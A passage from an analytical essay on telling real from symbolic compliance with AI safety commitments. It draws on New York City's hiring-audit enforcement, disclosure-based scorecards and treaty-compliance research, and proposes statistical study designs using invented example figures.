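An honest audit can also hide bias. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's guidance because its example calculation appears to merge data from different positions and different employers. Suppose a tool recommends 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women for one job, and 20 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women for another. In each job, the tool recommends one sex at half the rate of the other, a ratio of 0.5. If the auditor merges the two jobs, the totals are 60 of 200 men and 60 of 200 women, and the ratio is 1, which indicates no disparity.

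Two honest auditors might disagree about the same tool. The city's rules largely let them decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024).

### Checking the regulator

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same documents and found at least 17 potential problems.

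The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It also relied on complaints from the public, but 75 percent of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department. A low number of complaints was therefore very weak evidence that employers were complying.

The city's records made it look as if nearly all of the 32 companies were following the law. But the state auditors also reviewed published documents, so their count doesn't show how many companies used biased tools.

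The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and said it would interview employers and watch demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. By November 2026 it had more money and staff, a new research division, and a commissioner known for aggressive enforcement, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools, which suggests that employers' lawyers take the department more seriously. But budget and staff are weak evidence about a regulator for the same reasons they are weak evidence about a company.

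AI developers also decide whether some of their safety rules apply, as xAI did when it exempted a coding model from its limit on dishonesty. A simple remedy would be to require any company that claims an exemption to file a short, dated statement of its reasons. Researchers could then count exemptions separately from breaches, and regulators could check a sample of them.

### Scorecards can reward better documents

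Public scorecards put pressure on companies that no inspector visits. But most scorecards rely on what companies publish, so a company can raise its score by changing only what it discloses. Wang and colleagues thought it fairer to rely on companies' own disclosures than on leaks or press reports, but acknowledged that this let companies control their own scores. A company could gain a point by describing something it had done for years, or avoid embarrassment by hiding a bad result.

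Stelling and colleagues tell each company how it could improve its score on each of their 65 criteria. They hope that companies will want to protect their reputations, and some of the suggestions could lead to better practice. But the easiest way to respond to a suggestion is to add a paragraph. Suppose a company would gain five points by writing a policy on internal audits, which would take a lawyer a week. Carrying out the policy would take ten auditors a year and earn no further points. A company that cared only about its score would write the policy but not carry it out.

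Other fields have long had trouble telling real compliance from symbolic compliance. *Null Compliance* cites research showing that measurements become less reliable as people use them to make decisions, and that companies and their auditors have falsified air pollution data. If AI companies all copied the provisions that score best, their framework scores would become more alike even if their practices did not. The 2026 correlations between framework scores and safety grades might then disappear.

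A company whose score rises may be gaming the scorecard, or it may have written a policy that it will carry out later. Scorers could check by keeping some criteria secret until after the scoring. If companies improved only on the published criteria, they were probably working on their documents rather than their practices. Scorecards could also give credit for disclosing a failed test, so that honest companies don't score lower than silent ones.

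Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to clarify whether the commitment changed what they did. This is the right question, but a company is not a reliable judge of what it would have done without the commitment, and it has an interest in the answer.

### Who would have complied anyway?

By the 1990s, several international relations scholars had noticed that countries usually keep their treaties, even though hardly anyone punishes them for breaking one. They concluded that treaties need little enforcement and that better advice, more openness and help for struggling governments would resolve most breaches.

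Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that a high rate of compliance may mean only that the treaties were easy. In their example, a school board member wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She counts the mistakes at their concerts and finds no more than in a district that kept its rehearsals, but her orchestras may have switched to easier music. Governments also choose what to attempt, and they seldom spend years negotiating agreements that they expect to break.

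To allow for this, Downs and his colleagues proposed measuring a treaty's "depth of cooperation", meaning how far it requires countries to depart from what they would have done without it. Researchers could estimate what countries would have done from conditions at signing or from the trend beforehand. Suppose one developer already tests its models for four weeks, promises to continue, and keeps that promise without changing anything. Another also tests for four weeks, promises ten and manages eight, so it breaks its promise but doubles its testing time.

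Deeper agreements also need more enforcement. Downs and his colleagues modelled two countries that each charge a 100 percent tariff and can agree to lower it. If both cut tariffs by 5 percent, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to stop either from cheating. Even the threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. The figures depend on the model's assumptions, but they show why good compliance with a shallow agreement is a poor reason to expect compliance with a demanding one. This matters for the Seoul commitments because signatories set their own risk thresholds, and so choose how demanding their promises are.

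### The dispute over IMF commitments

The best-known attempt to test whether signing an agreement changes a country's behavior, or whether the countries that sign would have behaved that way anyway, concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty. Countries that accept it promise not to restrict ordinary payments to foreigners, such as payments for imports. The Fund does not directly reward countries for signing or punish them for refusing. Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, found that signatories were up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than similar countries that had not signed.

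But von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, showed that much of the change came before countries signed. In data covering up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, signatories restricted payments in 26 percent of the years observed and non-signatories in 76 percent. Among countries that eventually signed, however, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent in roughly the four years before signing. This fits the Fund's practice of encouraging countries to sign once they had removed their restrictions.

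Von Stein then used a single statistical model to estimate both which countries would sign and which would impose restrictions. The model allowed for hidden influences on both, such as a government's commitment to open markets. The estimated effect of signing fell to about 13 points, and von Stein concluded that the treaty did little by itself to constrain governments.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that a treaty can both attract well-behaved countries and make them behave better. A government that expects to lose its reputation by breaking a promise will sign only if it intends to comply. Once it has signed, it has an extra reason to comply when circumstances change. Governments may also reform early because they plan to sign, in which case some of the improvement before signing is an effect of the treaty.

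They also argued that most of the drop from 27 to 13 points came from other choices in von Stein's model, especially how it handled the time since a country's last restriction. When they changed only the allowance for hidden influences, the estimate for countries one year past their last restriction fell by only 3.5 points, from 16.4 to 12.9.

Simmons and Hopkins preferred to compare each new signatory with a country that had restricted payments equally often over the previous four years and resembled it in other ways. They used openness to foreign capital, membership of the world trade system and democracy as signs of political will. They estimated that signing reduced the likelihood of restrictions in the following year by 24.2 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 3.9 to 43.1 points, so the effect could be small or very large. They found good matches for only 42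 to 47 of the 66 signings, and the method can't rule out unmeasured differences between the matched countries.

The treaty probably had some effect, but the estimated size depends heavily on the method. The raw gap of 50 points between signatories and non-signatories greatly exaggerates the effect, since even the larger estimates are about half that. With only a dozen or so AI developers, statistical corrections can't make up for missing information about what companies did before they signed.

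### Other reasons for companies to behave alike

Companies may have similar texts and similar practices because something else shapes both. A safety researcher who moves from one developer to another may bring the same ways of writing a framework and running tests. Developers also use many of the same benchmarks and outside testers. A large customer may send every supplier the same list of security requirements, and laws such as California's SB 53 apply to large developers whether or not they signed anything.

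These causes are hard to separate with so few companies. In Wang and colleagues' study, for example, the six Frontier Model Forum members, which scored highest, were all among the first seven companies to sign. Inflection was the only other early signer, and we can't learn much from one company about the difference between joining the forum and signing early.

Researchers should adjust only for influences that were settled before companies signed, such as their size and home country, because some later influences could be results of signing. The White House commitments, for example, called for a forum or other mechanism for sharing information. If signing led companies to join such a forum, and they learned better methods there, adjusting for membership would remove part of the effect that researchers wanted to measure.

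### Comparing every pair of companies

To find out whether companies with similar written policies also have similar practices, researchers could compare pairs of companies, measuring how much their policies differ and how much their practices differ. The policy score could be the percentage of listed duties on which the two policies disagree. The practice score should come from inspections or test records, because a company's own description of its practice is another written claim. The figures below are invented.

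| Pair | Difference in text (T) | Difference in practice (P) |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 10 | 15 |
| A and C | 30 | 35 |
| A and D | 50 | 45 |
| B and C | 20 | 30 |
| B and D | 40 | 40 |
| C and D | 30 | 15 |

The researchers then fit the line P = a + b × T. Both columns average 30, so the slope is:

b = Σ(T − 30)(P − 30) ÷ Σ(T − 30)² = 700 ÷ 1,000 = 0.7

The intercept, a, is 30 − 0.7 × 30, or 9. Because the slope is 0.7, a pair of companies whose texts differ by 10 points more than another pair's tends to differ by 7 points more in practice.

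An ordinary significance test would assume that the six pairs are independent, but they aren't. If an inspector judged company D too harshly, the mistake would affect all three pairs that include D. The problem grows with the number of companies, because the number of pairs grows faster. Nine companies make 36 pairs, all based on data from only those nine companies.

A permutation test deals with this by shuffling companies instead of pairs. Researchers keep the practice scores fixed and reassign the four policies at random, so that A might get C's policy and C might get D's. They then recalculate the text differences and the slope. Four policies can be assigned in 24 ways, including the real one. In this example, only the real arrangement gives a slope as high as 0.7, and the next highest is 0.65. If text and practice were unrelated, the real arrangement would have a 1 in 24 chance, or about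 4 percent, of giving the highest slope. With only four companies, the test can't give stronger evidence than this. Nine companies have 362,880 arrangements, so a computer would normally try a random sample of them.

The researchers could extend the equation to allow for common causes, for example by recording whether two companies answer to different laws (L) and how little their safety staff overlap (S):

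P = a + b × T + c × L + d × S

They would then shuffle only the part of the text differences that L and S don't explain. Shuffling all of the differences would also break any link between companies' texts and the laws that apply to them.

This design can't compare signatories of the same commitment, because the text difference between any two of them would be zero. It works better for companies' own frameworks, which vary. It also doesn't distinguish good practice from bad, since two equally careless companies count as similar. A positive slope shows that texts predict practice, but not that they cause it.

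### Comparing changes before and after signing

Researchers can estimate the effect of signing by comparing how much signers and non-signers changed over the same period, a method called difference-in-differences. For example, inspectors could check what share of a standard set of safety tests each company completes before its releases, and researchers could compare how that share changed in each group.

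| | Three years before signing | One year before | One year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signers | 45% | 60% | 75% |
| Non-signers | 15% | 30% | 45% |

After signing, the signers complete 30 percentage points more of the tests than the non-signers do. They have also improved by 15 points since before they signed. A government that wanted to praise the commitment could quote either figure. But the non-signers improved just as much:

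Effect = (75 − 60) − (45 − 30) = 0

Signing had no effect here. The signers were already 30 points ahead, and the improvement came from something that affected every company, such as cheaper testing tools.

With many companies and years, researchers would get the same kind of estimate from a regression:

Practice = company effect + year effect + d × signed + error

The company effect accounts for lasting differences between companies, and the year effect accounts for changes they all share. "Signed" equals 1 for a company from the time it signs and 0 otherwise, so d is the estimated effect of signing.

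This method assumes that signers and non-signers would have changed by the same amount if nobody had signed. The earliest column helps to check that. Suppose the non-signers had stayed at 30 percent throughout. The estimated effect of signing would then be 15 points, but the signers had already gained 15 points on the non-signers before they signed, so they may just have continued to improve at the same pace. Such earlier trends do occur: restrictions fell before countries accepted Article VIII.

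The method can also miss a real effect. If companies improve their testing because they expect to sign, the figures from one year before signing already include some of the commitment's effect. Researchers should therefore take their baseline from before the negotiations. Non-signers might also copy the signers, and if they increased their testing by as much as the signers did, the estimate would be zero.

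### A feasible study for AI

The White House accord of September 2026 would be a reasonable case to study, because the six signatories promised internal controls and outside assessment, and researchers could still reconstruct what those companies did before signing. Researchers could compare them with Amazon, Microsoft, Cohere, Mistral, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai. Amazon and Microsoft would be the most useful comparisons because they are subject to many of the same laws as the signatories and serve many of the same customers. The Chinese companies are a poorer match because their government already requires tests before launch.

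Researchers would measure individual model releases, ideally at least two per company from before the negotiations and two from after the signing. But each company decided only once whether to sign, so the statistical test should treat each company as one case, and 50 releases from 13 companies would count as 13 cases.

For each release, the researchers would record:

- the share of a fixed list of tests that the company finished before the release date
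- the number of days between the last important test result and the release
- whether a bad result delayed the release or changed the model
- how long the company took to report any breach to a regulator
- how many of the company's claims an inspector could confirm

To avoid the problem researchers had in New York, outsiders would need a complete list of releases, with a reason for each one that a company considered exempt. Archived web pages would show what companies had published at the time. Where older models are still available, outsiders could run the same tests on models from before and after the accord.

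The people who score the evidence should not know which company it came from or whether the release came before or after the signing. This is hard because an expert may recognise a company from its jargon. A separate team could copy the relevant facts onto a standard form, leaving out names, dates and product details. Two people would then score each form independently. Wang and colleagues' two scorers often disagreed, so a new study should test its questions first and drop any that scorers can't answer consistently.

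Inspection would be the hardest part to arrange. An independent auditor should choose which releases to examine and see the original, dated test logs, launch approvals and messages. Companies might agree if the researchers received only the scores. If a company refused, the researchers should record its score as missing rather than zero, and report how much the conclusions could change if that score were the best or worst possible.

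They should also publish their predictions and methods before they see the results, so that they can't choose a favourable interpretation afterwards.

| Hypothesis | Results that would support it | Results that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Similar texts predict similar practice | Pairs with similar frameworks have similar inspection results, even without the leading companies | The slope is close to zero, or appears only in companies' own reports |
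| Careful companies are more likely to sign | Signers were already ahead before the negotiations | The two groups started level |
| Signing improves practice | The groups had similar trends beforehand, then inspectors find larger gains among signers | Both groups gain equally, with no sign that non-signers copied signers |
| Compliance is symbolic | Signers' documents improve but their test records and launch decisions do not | Bad results begin to delay or change releases |
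| Common causes make companies alike | The link between text and practice disappears once researchers allow for earlier differences in staff, customers and law | The link stays about as strong |

Several of these hypotheses could be true at once. Careful companies might be more likely to sign and also improve more afterwards, as Simmons and Hopkins argued about countries.

The researchers could test whether signers gained more than chance would explain by shuffling which six of the 13 companies counted as signers. There are 1,716 ways to choose six. If fewer than 5 percent of them gave a difference as large as the real one, chance would be an unlikely explanation. With so few companies, the study could probably detect only a large effect, so the accord might have made a modest difference even if the study found no significant one. Repeating the same measurements after later commitments would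 gradually narrow the uncertainty, especially if some companies declined to sign.
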